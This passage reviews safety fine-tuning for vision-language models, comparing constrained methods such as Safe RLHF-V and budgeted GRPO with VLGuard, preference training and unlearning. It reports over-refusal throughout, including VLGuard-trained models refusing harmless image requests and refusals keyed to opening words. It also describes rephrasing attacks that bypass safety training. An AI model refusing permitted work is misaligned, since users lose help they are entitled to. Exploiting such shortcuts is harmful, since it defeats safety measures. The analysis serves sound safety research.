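The last part of the step updates the multiplier. The average cost of one batch is noisy, so Ji and colleagues use a moving average over recent batches. This reduces the noise but delays the response to real change. Suppose the moving average weights its old value at 90% and the new batch at 10%. If the policy's average cost suddenly fell from +1 to −0.5, the moving average would stay above zero for ten more batches, and the multiplier would keep rising even though the policy was already within a budget of 0.

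The moving average in Safe RLHF-V can also let safe batches offset unsafe ones, so offsetting can happen over time as well as between prompts. Peng, Guo and colleagues, in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this kind of offsetting "safety compensation", a weakness of limits that apply only on average.

The main text and appendix of the Safe RLHF-V preprint describe different rules for updating the multiplier λ. In the main text, λ can rise to a cap and fall to zero, which fits a simple additive rule with an upper limit, like the one Liu and colleagues use. The appendix instead gives the logarithmic rule from Dai and colleagues, under which λ has no cap and never reaches zero. If the step size is 0.04 and the average cost stays 0.5 below the budget, the bounded rule takes λ from 1 to zero in 50 updates. The logarithmic rule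 takes about 450 updates just to reach 0.1, because its steps shrink as λ does. Anyone reproducing the method therefore has to check the code to see which rule it uses. The preprint also gives no value for the cap.

### What the multiplier did during training

Ji and colleagues plot the multiplier, reward and cost during training and describe three phases. In the first, the average cost of the model's replies is far above the budget, so the multiplier quickly rises to its cap and stays there for a while as unsafe replies become less common. In the second, the multiplier, reward and cost all oscillate, with the average cost staying near the budget. In the third, reward and cost settle and the multiplier falls to zero.

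The cap was apparently high enough in this run, since the average cost came down to the budget. The fall to zero is harder to interpret. It should mean that the limit no longer restricts the policy, but the KL penalty pulls the policy back towards the starting model, which was well over the budget.

The policy may have almost stopped generating harmful replies. PPO learns only from replies that the policy generates, so the reward model would seldom have given a harmful reply a high score. Alternatively, training may have ended before the average cost could drift up and reactivate the multiplier. A longer run would help distinguish between these explanations.

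### Does the starting value matter?

Ji and colleagues tested whether it is worthwhile to update the multiplier, which sets the weight on harm. They trained Qwen2-VL-7B with a range of starting values for the multiplier, keeping it fixed in one set of runs and updating it during training in the other.

When the weight was held fixed during training, larger values first raised and then lowered the win rates for both helpfulness and safety, roughly following a parabola. At extreme values, the model collapsed and wrote illogical replies or gibberish. When the weight was updated during training, both win rates stayed near 70% regardless of its starting value.

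Safety surprisingly falls at high weights, even though more weight on harm should make replies safer. The model's collapse probably explains the fall. GPT-4o is instructed to favour detailed arguments against harm, so a model that no longer writes sensibly would lose many comparisons even on safety.

The experiment is good evidence that updating the multiplier saves developers a search for the right weight, but weaker evidence that it gives a better final model. That depends on how the result from the best fixed weight compares with 70%, because a developer who can do several training runs would choose that weight. Ji and colleagues update the multiplier during training, whereas *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes a fixed penalty for exceeding the limit.

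### Results on three models

Ji and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B with Safe RLHF-V. The table shows each trained model's win rates against its original version on BeaverTails-V and two other safety datasets, with helpfulness listed before safety.

| Test set | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.6-7B | Qwen2-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails-V | 0.770 / 0.579 | 0.630 / 0.580 | 0.720 / 0.689 |
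| MM-SafetyBench | 0.774 / 0.720 | 0.704 / 0.705 | 0.578 / 0.780 |
| SPA-VL | 0.613 / 0.620 | 0.679 / 0.684 | 0.626 / 0.683 |

Every figure is above 0.5, but some only modestly. A win rate measured on 500 prompts, for example, has a margin of error of about 4 points, so small differences between methods could be due to chance.

For comparison, Ji and colleagues also trained each model with PPO and DPO on the helpfulness labels alone and on the safety labels alone. The next table shows the win rates averaged over the same three test sets, again with helpfulness first.

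| Training | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.6-7B | Qwen2-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, helpfulness only | 0.594 / 0.590 | 0.662 / 0.548 | 0.583 / 0.528 |
| PPO, safety only | 0.403 / 0.874 | 0.534 / 0.628 | 0.399 / 0.786 |
| DPO, helpfulness only | 0.747 / 0.418 | 0.598 / 0.504 | 0.659 / 0.565 |
| DPO, safety only | 0.413 / 0.774 | 0.409 / 0.659 | 0.578 / 0.755 |
| Safe RLHF-V | 0.719 / 0.640 | 0.671 / 0.656 | 0.641 / 0.717 |

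The trade-off is clearest for LLaVA-1.5 on BeaverTails-V. PPO on safety alone had a win rate of 0.957 for safety and 0.253 for helpfulness, compared with 0.579 and 0.770 for Safe RLHF-V. The constrained method gave up most of the available safety gain for much more helpfulness. This is consistent with its training objective, which rewards only further gains in helpfulness once the average cost is within the budget. A developer who wanted a safer model would set a stricter budget, and tests at several budgets would show how much helpfulness is lost.

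The value of the extra helpfulness is less certain, because the test prompts mostly concern harmful subjects. The model could score higher because it explains its refusals and offers alternatives, or because it gives fuller answers to questions it should not answer. Separate results on harmless prompts would show whether the safety-only model refuses too much and whether Safe RLHF-V avoids this.

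Safe RLHF-V also beat PPO trained only for helpfulness, on safety in all nine comparisons and on helpfulness in eight. The helpfulness result is odd, since removing the limit on harm should never lower the highest reward a policy can reach. Ji and colleagues suggest that the cost model stabilises training by keeping the policy from exploring bad replies. The helpfulness-only runs may also have needed different settings, or GPT-4o may have scored cautious advice as helpful when the reward model did not.

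DPO is a stronger alternative to Safe RLHF-V on Qwen2-VL. Training with DPO on the safety labels alone made the model both safer and more helpful than the original on all three test sets. On average, the result was somewhat safer than with Safe RLHF-V but somewhat less helpful. DPO also needs no reward model, cost model or critic. On both LLaVA models, however, the same training reduced helpfulness, so the advantage of a separate constraint depends on the starting model.

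The models also differed in how much their unsafe replies depended on the picture. When Ji and colleagues replaced the BeaverTails-V images with blank ones, LLaVA-1.5's rate of unsafe replies fell only from 55.4% to 45.5%, while Qwen2-VL's fell from 41.2% to 8.3%. Qwen2-VL's safety gain on this dataset is therefore better evidence that the method can reduce harm caused by the content of images.

### Comparison with earlier multimodal methods

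Two further comparison methods, RLHF-V and LLaVA-RLHF, had a different purpose and used neither a separate cost model nor a limit on harm. According to *COSMO-RL* (2025), RLHF-V aims to reduce hallucinations (statements that the image does not support) by learning from preferences about individual segments of a reply. LLaVA-RLHF gives the reward model extra factual information, making it harder for the policy to earn a high score with a reply that merely sounds right.

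On BeaverTails-V, LLaVA-RLHF raised LLaVA-1.5's helpfulness win rate to 0.738 but lowered its safety win rate to 0.435. RLHF-V reached 0.562 for safety but only 0.110 for helpfulness. Part of that low helpfulness score could be because RLHF-V removes unsupported statements, which may shorten replies, while the judge's instructions favour detail. Neither method was designed for safety, so outperforming them is weaker evidence for the constraint than outperforming PPO or DPO trained on the same data.

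The comparison leaves out *MM-RLHF*, in which Zhang, Yu and colleagues built a dataset of 120,000 comparisons labelled by people. They argue that earlier alignment work made progress only in narrow areas such as hallucination. Their dataset is nearly four times the size of BeaverTails-V, whose reply labels probably came mostly from GPT-4o. Training on both would help show how much the results depend on the source of the labels.

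### What the 34% gains mean

Ji and colleagues report improvements of 34.2% in safety and 34.3% in helpfulness, both in their summary of results and in the abstract of their conference paper. These figures appear to be relative increases over a win rate of 0.5. Averaged over the three models and three test sets above, the safety win rate is 0.671, which is 34.2% above 0.5, but the helpfulness win rate is 0.677, which is 35.4% above it. LLaVA-1.6 alone gains 34.2% in helpfulness, close to the reported figure, but only 31.3% in safety. The exact calculation is therefore unclear, although the reported gains are about the right size.

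A win rate of 0.671 means that GPT-4o preferred the trained model's reply about twice as often as the original model's. It could prefer the new reply even when neither was harmful, so the 34.2% improvement does not mean 34.2% fewer harmful replies. In the published example about manipulating colleagues, the original model refuses in one sentence. The trained model describes the picture, explains that manipulation is unethical and suggests honest ways to influence people. GPT-4o rated the second reply both safer and more helpful. It probably is better, but the original model had already withheld the harmful help.

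The preprint reports attack success rates for the separate safety filter, but only win rates for the models trained with Safe RLHF-V. It does not give these models' average cost on the test prompts, so it is unclear whether they met the cost budget outside training.

### General ability and newer models

The preprint's opening question is how to improve reasoning while satisfying safety constraints, whereas the conference abstract's is how to preserve capabilities. But the preprint contains no standard capability test, such as MMMU or MathVista, and the conference abstract reports no capability result. The supervised loss may have protected the models' skill with images, or that skill may have declined while replies became longer and more polite. Later work has tested capability more directly. For example, *Think-Reflect-Revise* (2025) reports that its training raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's rate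 of safe replies from 42.8% to 87.7% while its MMMU performance remained stable.

All three of Ji and colleagues' models are also small and old by 2026 standards. LLaVA-1.5 dates from 2023 and the other two from 2024, so the results may not carry over to newer models that already refuse too much when they receive an image. *SafeGRPO* (late 2025) applied safety training to Qwen3-VL models that reason before they answer. It computed rewards with rules rather than with models trained on human preferences.

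## Safety budgets in group-based reinforcement learning

SafeGRPO takes part of its name from group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares several replies to the same prompt. GRPO needs no critic, so it uses less memory than the PPO training in Safe RLHF-V. Developers can add a safety budget and a multiplier to GRPO. If they do this in the obvious way, GRPO's advantage scaling can cancel the multiplier, and a scorer whose average is wrong can make the multiplier enforce the wrong limit.

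### Comparing replies to the same prompt

DeepSeek introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) to avoid training a critic, which is typically about as large as the policy. A critic is also hard to train for language models, because the reward model usually scores only the finished reply.

GRPO instead samples a group of replies to each prompt and uses their average reward as the expected score:

advantage of a reply = (its reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

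Every token in a reply gets the same advantage. The policy update then uses a clipped objective, as in PPO, with the KL penalty as a separate term in the loss. DeepSeek sampled 64 replies to each mathematics question, but the safety experiment described below used four.

The standard deviation measures how widely the rewards in a group vary. Dividing by it gives nearly every group advantages of a similar size. A group with harm scores between 0.01 and 0.03 therefore affects training about as much as one with scores between 0.1 and 0.7, even though the differences in the first group may be noise. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) describes this as a bias towards very easy or very hard questions, where nearly all replies earn the same reward.

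The same paper points out that GRPO also divides each reply's contribution by its length, which weakens the penalty on each token of a long bad reply. Harmful answers tend to be longer than refusals, so this could make harmful compliance harder to remove.

### Separate budgets for harm and over-refusal

Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*, adds two budgets to GRPO. The training prompts come already sorted into harmful and harmless ones. A scorer reads each request and reply, but not the image, and estimates up to three probabilities:

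- p_h, that the reply gives substantive help with a harmful request
- p_r, that the reply declines the request
- p_f, that the reply usefully addresses the request

The base reward is 1 − p_h for a harmful prompt and 0.65 · p_f + 0.35 · (1 − p_r) for a harmless one. The policy maximises its average subject to

average p_h on harmful prompts ≤ ε_h

average p_r on harmless prompts ≤ ε_r

where ε_h and ε_r are the two budgets. Each has its own multiplier. Training subtracts λ_h · p_h from the reward on harmful prompts and λ_r · p_r on harmless ones. After each policy step, it updates both multipliers by the additive rule, using a moving average of the scores, a step size of 0.5 and a cap of 10.

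These budgets are easier to interpret than the one in Safe RLHF-V, which limits an average cost in arbitrary units. A developer can, for example, cap harmful help at 10% of harmful prompts and refusals at 10% of harmless ones. Safe replies to harmless prompts cannot offset harmful replies to harmful ones, because each average covers only one kind of prompt. However, someone has to sort the prompts in advance, which is difficult when the harm depends on how the text and image combine.

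In Safe RLHF, a harmful answer can receive a high reward for helpfulness, so the multiplier has to make the harm penalty large enough to outweigh it. Han's base reward already penalises harm on harmful prompts, even when the multiplier λ_h is zero. Raising λ_h only strengthens that penalty relative to the rewards on harmless prompts, so it has no effect if training normalises every group's rewards to the same scale.

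### How standardising cancels the multiplier

On a harmful prompt, the full reward is 1 − (1 + λ_h) · p_h. Suppose four replies have harm scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.7. The table compares their rewards and GRPO advantages for multipliers of 0 and 3.

| Harm score | Reward, λ = 0 | Advantage, λ = 0 | Reward, λ = 3 | Advantage, λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | +1.18 | 0.6 | +1.18 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | +0.78 | 0.2 | +0.78 |
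| 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.78 | −1.4 | −0.78 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | −1.18 | −1.8 | −1.18 |

A multiplier of 3 makes the differences between rewards and their standard deviation both four times as large, so the advantages and the policy update stay the same. If harm remains above the budget, the multiplier keeps rising without making the policy any safer.

The cancellation is complete here because the base reward and the penalty depend on the same score. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, derive the general case. If training adds up the reward and costs before standardising, the effective weight on cost k is

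λ_k · (standard deviation of cost k) / (standard deviation of the combined reward)

The effective weight can therefore be too large as well as too small. Girgis and colleagues trained a simple agent to reach a goal on a grid while avoiding squares of lava. The agent avoided lava almost as much as it could, even when the lava cost had a weight of only 0.01. A likely reason is that many groups contained no run that reached the goal. The runs in those groups differed only in their lava cost, so standardising gave that cost full weight.

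### Two ways to keep the multiplier

The simplest repair is to subtract the group average without dividing by the standard deviation, as *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* recommends for other reasons. The other repair, which Girgis and colleagues call Constrained GRPO, standardises the base reward and each cost separately, then applies the multipliers:

advantage = standardised base reward − λ · standardised cost

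The published version also rescales the weights on the reward and all costs so that they add up to one, but Han uses the simpler form above. Both repairs preserve the effect of the multiplier on the same four replies:

| Harm score | Unscaled, λ = 0 | Unscaled, λ = 3 | Standardised separately, λ = 0 | Standardised separately, λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +0.3 | +1.2 | +1.18 | +4.71 |
| 0.2 | +0.2 | +0.8 | +0.78 | +3.14 |
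| 0.6 | −0.2 | −0.8 | −0.78 | −3.14 |
| 0.7 | −0.3 | −1.2 | −1.18 | −4.71 |

Unscaled advantages follow the original constrained problem more closely. Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that standardising rewards and costs separately changes that problem, because it still magnifies small differences within a group. But the multipliers then keep the same meaning when rewards and costs have different scales.

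*GDPO* (2026), which trains with several rewards but no budgets, also standardises each reward separately. It then rescales the total across the whole batch, which keeps the size of the updates stable. If a budget were added, though, a rising multiplier would work partly by shrinking the advantages on other prompts.

Girgis and colleagues tested their repair on driving with a 3-billion-parameter multimodal model, with the target of staying within the drivable area in 99% of scenes. The model did so in 92.8% of real scenes, which missed the target but improved on the 88.7% reached when training combined the rewards first. On school mathematics problems, where correctness was one of the constraints, the repair raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 73.1% to 88.7%. None of their tests involved harmful requests or refusals.

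### When the scorer's average is wrong

Comparing replies within a group only requires the scorer to rank them correctly. A budget also requires the scorer's average score to match the true rate of harm or refusal. For example, cubing the four harm scores above keeps their order but lowers their average from 0.40 to 0.14, while raising the original scores to the power 0.3 increases the average to 0.72.

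Let b be the scorer's bias, meaning its average score minus the true rate. The multiplier stops moving when the average score equals the budget ε, so the true rate at that point is ε − b. Han shows that training can end in three states:

| End state | Multiplier | True rate |
|---|---|---|
| Settled | Between zero and the cap | Equal to ε − b |
| Switched off | Zero | At or below ε − b |
| Stuck at the cap | At the cap | At or above ε − b |

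Han's main scorer was Qwen3.5-4B, an open model that he did not train further. Following *LLM-as-Jev* (2026), he gave it a question with numbered answers and read the probability it assigned to each number. On replies to harmless prompts, its average refusal probability was 0.18, although only 2% of the replies were refusals. With this bias of 0.16 and a budget of 0.10, the multiplier could settle only at a true refusal rate of 0.10 − 0.16 = −0.06, which is impossible.

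No policy can refuse −6% of requests, so the multiplier on refusal keeps rising. At an average score of 0.18, it rises by 0.5 × (0.18 − 0.10) = 0.04 per step, or about 3.2 over the 80 steps of training. In Han's runs, the multiplier reached between 1.5 and 3.0. At 0.04 per step, it would take about 250 steps to reach the cap, so training ended first. But safety had already begun to suffer, because pressure against refusing harmless requests also makes a model less likely to refuse harmful ones.

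Han tested all three states with a second scorer, Jev, a TypeSafe AI model that returns probabilities instead of text. He distorted its scores without changing their order, and used the distorted scores only in the penalties and the multiplier updates. Both budgets were 0.10.

| Scores | Multiplier on harm | Harmful replies, average of three runs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Raised to the power 0.3 (too high) | Rose to the cap of 10 | 7.1 |
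| Unchanged | Settled | 7.5 |
| Corrected with labelled replies | Settled | 5.8 |
| Raised to the power 3 (too low) | Returned to zero | 12.2 |

The multipliers reached the predicted state in every run. Scores that were too low led to the most harm because the budget appeared to be met almost from the start. Scores that were too high led to no more harm than the original scores, but the result depended on the cap instead of the budget.

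### Correcting the scores with labelled replies

Calibration reduces the bias by adjusting scores to match observed rates. Han first trains the policy without a budget and saves its replies to the training prompts. A judge then labels a few hundred of these replies. About 200 labels per question brought the bias down to about 0.01.

Han uses these labels to fit an isotonic map, a step function that never decreases as the raw score rises. Suppose 2% of labelled replies with refusal scores between 0.1 and 0.3 are refusals. The map converts every score in that range to 0.02. It preserves the broad order of the replies but removes small differences between their scores.

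For this reason, Han uses the calibrated scores only in the penalties and the multiplier updates. The base reward keeps the raw scores, which still distinguish between similar replies. In a single run with Jev, the harm rate rose from 5.7% to 7.0% when the base reward also used the calibrated scores.

*JEV versus LLMs* (2026) notes that probabilities calibrated on one set of texts may be wrong on another, so calibration can stop working as the policy's replies change. Han therefore labels replies from the whole unconstrained run, not only from the starting model. The bias in the refusal scores stayed between 0.14 and 0.18, so one correction was enough. The bias in the harm scores varied more. It averaged only −0.02 over the run, but the scores were far too low early in training.

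The map also copies any mistakes the judge makes. Han used Qwen3.8-Max both to label replies for calibration and to evaluate the finished models, which could favour the calibrated method. But fitting the map to labels from Llama-3.3-70B instead gave a harm rate of 6.6%, compared with 6.1% for the original map, so the choice of judge doesn't explain most of the improvement.

### Results on Qwen3-VL-2B

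Han trained Qwen3-VL-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters, on 120 harmful and 200 harmless prompts. He chose harmful prompts to which the original model gave both harmful and safe replies, since a group of identical replies provides no training signal for GRPO. He set both budgets to 0.10.

Harm was measured on 1,037 adversarial prompts from four sources and on HADES, a separate test set that hides harmful intent in altered images. Over-refusal was measured on 100 harmless but risky-looking prompts from MOSSBench. The rows with budgets use separate standardisation, and the results for all trained models are averages over three runs.

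| Model | Harm, 1,037 prompts (%) | Harm, HADES (%) | Over-refusal, 100 prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.1 | 48.4 | 3.0 |
| GRPO without budgets | 8.9 | 28.9 | 1.3 |
| Budgets, raw scores | 7.6 | 23.6 | 2.7 |
| Budgets, calibrated scores | 4.8 | 12.8 | 4.0 |

Ordinary GRPO roughly halved the original model's harm rate, and the calibrated budgets roughly halved it again. The calibrated model was safer than the one without budgets in all three runs. The harm rate also fell from 10.1% to 5.1% when the harmful request appeared only in the picture. Harm rates were higher overall under a second judge that could see the images, but calibration still reduced them.

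A scorer without access to the image can still reduce harm that comes from images. Han argues that this works because a harmful reply usually reveals what the picture showed. In an earlier run, 32 of 59 harmful replies to image-based attacks named the activity in their first sentences. The other 27 did not, so the scorer could still miss replies that are dangerous only in light of the image.

Han also compared different ways of computing advantages. Each figure in the next table is the harm rate from a single run.

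| Advantages | No budgets (%) | Raw scores (%) | Calibrated scores (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined reward, standardised in each group | 8.0 | Not reported | 10.6 |
| Combined reward, standardised across the batch | 8.3 | 7.7 | 7.5 |
| Unscaled | 13.3 | 12.7 | 7.1 |
| Reward and costs standardised separately | 8.0 | 7.4 | 5.0 |

With calibration alone and standard GRPO advantages, the models were no safer than those trained without budgets, even though the multiplier rose as high as 4.7 over three runs. Calibration changes the penalty, so the cancellation is no longer exact, but standardising still keeps the size of the advantages constant. The two repairs also achieved little with raw scores.

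Without budgets, unscaled advantages did worse than standard GRPO, probably because they are smaller and so change the policy less. Part of the difference between the rows may come from the size of the updates, which makes comparisons within a row more reliable.

### What happened to over-refusal

Calibrated budgets raised over-refusal on the 100 MOSSBench prompts from 1.3% to 4.0%. The abstract instead reports over-refusal of "at most 2%" on 400 harmless prompts. This set appears to combine the 100 MOSSBench prompts with 300 easier ones from MSSBench, which tests whether a request is safe in the pictured situation. The models refused fewer than 1% of the MSSBench prompts. Both figures can be correct, but the MOSSBench result is more informative because over-refusal mainly affects requests that look risky.

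The increase is about three more refusals per hundred prompts, so it is small and uncertain, and it is well within the 10% budget. A plain safety instruction, without any training, reached a similar harm rate but made the model refuse 25% of the MOSSBench prompts.

However, the low refusal rate is not evidence that the refusal budget works, because the base reward was enough to keep refusals low. With calibrated scores, the policy never came close to refusing 10% of harmless requests, so the budget's multiplier stayed at or near zero. A stricter budget, such as 2%, would test whether this multiplier can limit over-refusal while the harm multiplier penalises harm.

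A refusal budget limits the average refusal rate, so the rate on one subject can still be high. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) addresses this in supervised fine-tuning of text-only models by setting a limit for each training example. In its tests on Llama-2-7B, limits on averages made refusals of unsafe prompts more likely than a fixed penalty did, but left more variation between prompts. One setting of the per-example method produced a refusal rate of 99.8%, but a win rate of only 45% against the original model on ordinary instructions.

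### How closely the budget controls harm

Han trained the model once at each of three harm budgets, using Jev's unmodified scores, to test whether the budget works as a control.

| Harm budget | Average harm score at the end of training | Harm on the 1,037 prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.23 | 12.2 |
| 0.20 | 0.15 | 12.0 |
| 0.10 | 0.12 | 7.6 |
| 0.05 | 0.09 | 6.5 |

Stricter budgets produced safer models. But training had not met the strictest budget after 80 steps, and its multiplier was still rising. Han reports that it settled in a run of 120 steps. Harm in the three runs with a budget of 0.10 was 7.6%, 5.1% and 9.8%, so the small difference between the two strictest budgets could be due to chance.

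The budget applies to training prompts, which Han chose for their difficulty, so it does not predict the harm rate on other prompts. With Qwen3.5-4B as the scorer and a calibrated budget of 10%, the harm rate was 4.8% on the main test but 12.8% on HADES, so an operator could not have relied on the budget to keep harmful replies to at most 10% on both tests.

The calibrated runs may not have settled either. In one of them, only 3.2% of replies to harmful training prompts were harmful over the last 20 steps. Han reports that the calibrated scores were within 3 percentage points of the labelled rates, so the average score was at most about 6%. This is below the budget, so the multiplier should still have been falling. In a longer run, the rate of harmful replies to these prompts might have risen towards 10%, which would make the finished model less safe than the one Han tested.

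Adjusting the weight on harm during training may also matter less than it seems. With Jev, a fixed weight of 2 gave a harm rate of 8.1%, about the same as the 7.6% from the budget of 0.10, while a fixed weight of 1.42 gave 12.0%. Han concludes that the weight must change during training to reach the right value, but each fixed weight had only one run, and identical settings have produced differences almost as large.

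Most of the evidence comes from a very small model. On an 8-billion-parameter model that already met the harm budget, the calibrated multiplier stayed inactive, while using raw scores raised harm from 3.7% to 4.7%. Calibration avoided that increase but did not make the model safer. The paper is also a preprint, and an AI research agent wrote and ran the training, evaluation and analysis code. Han states that the reported numbers were checked against the stored results. The evidence would be more convincing if another team replicated the results on a larger model that exceeds its harm budget.

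### CARGO-VL and groups of two

*CARGO-VL* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also adds budgets to GRPO, but uses them to train a multimodal model to handle images and retrieved text that disagree. Each question comes in four versions, in which both sources are right, only the image is right, only the text is right, or neither is. The model should answer the first three and abstain on the last. "Unsafe" here means giving an answer that neither source supports, rather than helping with a harmful request.

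The method limits unsupported answers to 35% and unnecessary abstentions to 10%. A third limit keeps accuracy from falling more than 5 points below the starting model's. Each limit has a multiplier, and training subtracts the resulting risk penalty from the reward before standardising the result within the group.

Jiang and colleagues chose this order because a penalty shared by every reply would disappear when GRPO subtracts the group average. Giving each reply its own cost avoids this, but dividing by the standard deviation can still cancel the multiplier. CARGO-VL could therefore fail in the way Girgis and colleagues describe.

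The problem is worse because CARGO-VL samples only two sets of replies to each question. Unless the two totals are equal, standardising gives the better set +1 and the worse set −1, however large the difference. *BalCapRL* (2026), a method for training image-captioning models, assumes groups of at least three to avoid such trivial results.

The multiplier λ can still change which set scores higher. Suppose one set has a reward of 2.0 and a risk cost of 0.2, while the other has a reward of 1.8 and no risk cost. The first scores higher if λ is below 1, and the second if λ is above 1. Raising λ from 0 to 0.9, or from 1.1 to 10, does not change the update. If reward and cost were standardised separately, the first set's advantage would be 1 − λ, so every change in λ would affect the update.

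Jiang and colleagues compared their multipliers with fixed penalties of 1.5 for an unsupported answer and 0.5 for an unnecessary abstention. On questions that neither source supported, the model was right 98.2% of the time with multipliers and 94.0% with fixed penalties. On a separate test of conflicting images and text, it abstained 1.1% of the time with multipliers and 42.0% with fixed penalties.

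This may be weaker evidence for adjustable multipliers than it looks, because the fixed penalties could have been too large. CARGO-VL updates its multipliers only 64 times during training. If the multiplier on unsupported answers starts at zero, it can rise by at most 0.0325 per update, even if the model answers every question it should decline. It would need at least 47 of the 64 updates to reach 1.5. In practice it probably stayed far below that, so the comparison may be mostly between a weak penalty and a strong one. That would explain the extra abstentions, but not the lower accuracy on unsupported questions. Runs with smaller fixed penalties, and with the reward and costs standardised separately, would show how much the multipliers contribute.

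## Fine-tuning methods that set no explicit constraint

Most published methods for making multimodal models safer set no limit on harm or over-refusal. The developer chooses training examples, a rule or a scoring formula, trains the model, and then measures how harmful and how cautious it has become. Many of these methods are simpler than Safe RLHF-V, and several largely preserve general skills in their developers' own tests. But their effects vary widely between models, and the simplest can teach a model to refuse almost everything.

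### Imitating refusals and ranking replies

*Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* introduced VLGuard in 2024, a dataset its creators describe as the first for fine-tuning multimodal models on safety. It contains about 2,000 harmful examples with refusals and about 1,000 harmless ones with answers, and the model learns to imitate both. Developers can mix these examples into visual instruction tuning or train on them afterwards. The model should keep its capabilities because the dataset is small and the harmless examples give it practice in answering. VLGuard's creators reported that models became much safer and stayed helpful, but warned that more sophisticated attacks might still succeed.

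Tests on newer models were less favourable. Ding, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models*, found that training on VLGuard lowered Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy on the general test MMMU from 51.0% to 41.6%, while InternVL2.5-8B lost less than 2 points. The trained Qwen2-VL refused 42% of harmless requests that came with a plain white image, but only 18% of the same requests in text alone. Most of the failed replies began with "I'm sorry", as do most of VLGuard's refusals. The model had apparently learned to associate any image with refusal.

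Preference pairs, such as those in SPA-VL, carry more information than VLGuard's stock refusals. Many pairs contain two safe replies, so the model can also learn which safe reply is more useful. Training on these pairs with DPO discourages large departures from the starting model, which should protect capability.

*When Helpers Become Hazards* (2026) compared training on SPA-VL with training on VLGuard, using SaLAD, a test of safety in daily life. SPA-VL gave a higher average score on two of three models (70.5% against 42.0%, and 70.8% against 57.3%) and a similar score on the third (67.5% against 69.0%). The models trained on VLGuard often gave a stock refusal. However, SPA-VL has only one label, so a developer who finds the trained model too cautious has no separate helpfulness label to give more weight.

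### Learning the wording instead of the harm

A model can correctly refuse harmful requests in a test by relying on superficial cues in their wording. Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Mirage*, counted the opening words of VLGuard's questions. One common question word opened more than 80% of the harmless questions, while "share" appeared only in harmful ones. A model could therefore fit many of the training examples using only the first word.

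To test for this shortcut, Chen and colleagues rephrased harmful questions to begin with the word typical of harmless ones, and harmless questions to begin with "share". The table shows the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B on VLGuard's questions. NPO and RMU are unlearning methods, explained in the next part.

| Training | Harmful replies, original wording (%) | Harmful replies, new opening word (%) | Harmless questions refused, original wording (%) | Harmless questions refused, new opening word (%) |
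|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3 | 90.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Supervised refusals | 0.2 | 55.0 | 4.5 | 91.8 |
| NPO | 2.5 | 12.9 | 2.5 | 11.7 |
| RMU | 1.3 | 10.2 | 1.3 | 7.6 |

Supervised training appears almost completely successful when the questions keep their original wording. Changing the opening word brings back much of the harmful behaviour and makes the model refuse almost every harmless question. Accuracy on four ordinary visual question tests fell by at most 1.3 points, so a developer who ran only the usual safety and capability tests would have seen no problem.

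The 55.0% success rate makes the weakness look somewhat worse than it is, because the attack tried three rephrasings of each question and counted as a success if any one worked. With a single rephrasing, the rate was 24.7%. But rephrasings without the special opening word had little effect, so the word must matter. An automated attack that added optimised text to the question succeeded only 5.5% of the time, which suggests the supervised model had learned some resistance to attacks but was still vulnerable to the rephrasing attack.

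Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, found a similar shortcut in text-only models. They removed the harmful part of each training request and kept the harmless remainder, such as a request for help creating a video. A model trained only on refusals refused 100% of these remainders. When the training also included harmless examples, it refused 71%. The rate fell to 45% when the researchers reworded the remainders to be much less like the originals.

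This explains why adding more harmless data doesn't always help. Xue and colleagues trained one version of a Llama 3 model on refusals and about 22,000 general instructions, and it refused 96% of a set of school mathematics problems. Another version, trained with only 248 harmless examples written to resemble the harmful ones, refused 1%. This second version also complied with more harmful requests, with an attack success rate of 8.0% on one test, compared with 1.4% for the first. On the hardest over-refusal test, the second version still refused 59% of harmless requests.

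### Unlearning harmful replies

Chen and colleagues propose unlearning as a remedy. Unlearning trains a model to stop producing certain content, without giving it a refusal to copy. If no refusal appears in the training data, the model cannot link one to a word like "share". Both of their methods minimise

loss on harmful examples + γ · loss on ordinary examples

where γ sets how strongly training protects ordinary skills.

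Negative preference optimisation (NPO) works like DPO with only the rejected half of each pair. For each harmful example, the loss is

−(2/β) · log σ(−β · log(probability now / probability in the starting model))

This pushes the probability down, but the push weakens as the probability falls. With β = 1, the push on an example that has become ten times less likely is about 18% of its original strength. Without this weakening, training could keep changing the model long after the harmful content had become rare.

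Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) changes the model's internal states instead. Training moves the model's state on a harmful example towards c · v, where v is a random vector and c is a scale. The later layers then receive meaningless input and cannot produce a useful harmful reply. In both methods, a second loss on ordinary examples protects the model's other skills. Chen and colleagues found that the protective losses developed for text-only models were not enough and often made training unstable, so they added ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

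RMU and NPO resist the change of opening word much better than supervised refusals do. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, they lowered scores on three capability tests (VQAv2, TextVQA and ScienceQA) by 0.4 to 1.8 points and hardly changed the score on a fourth, VizWiz. But most of RMU's safe replies are irrelevant to the request rather than refusals. On harmful VLGuard questions, 94% of its replies were irrelevant and only 5% were refusals, compared with 46% and 51% for NPO.

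An irrelevant reply counts as safe, but it is a poor response to someone who asks about self-harm and needs support. It also leaves a user with a legitimate question unaware that the model has declined to answer. The tests cover only replies, so they do not show whether the weights still contain the harmful knowledge. All the models tested belong to the LLaVA-1.5 family, which starts out very unsafe, so newer models may respond quite differently.

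### Where the 95% refusal rate comes from

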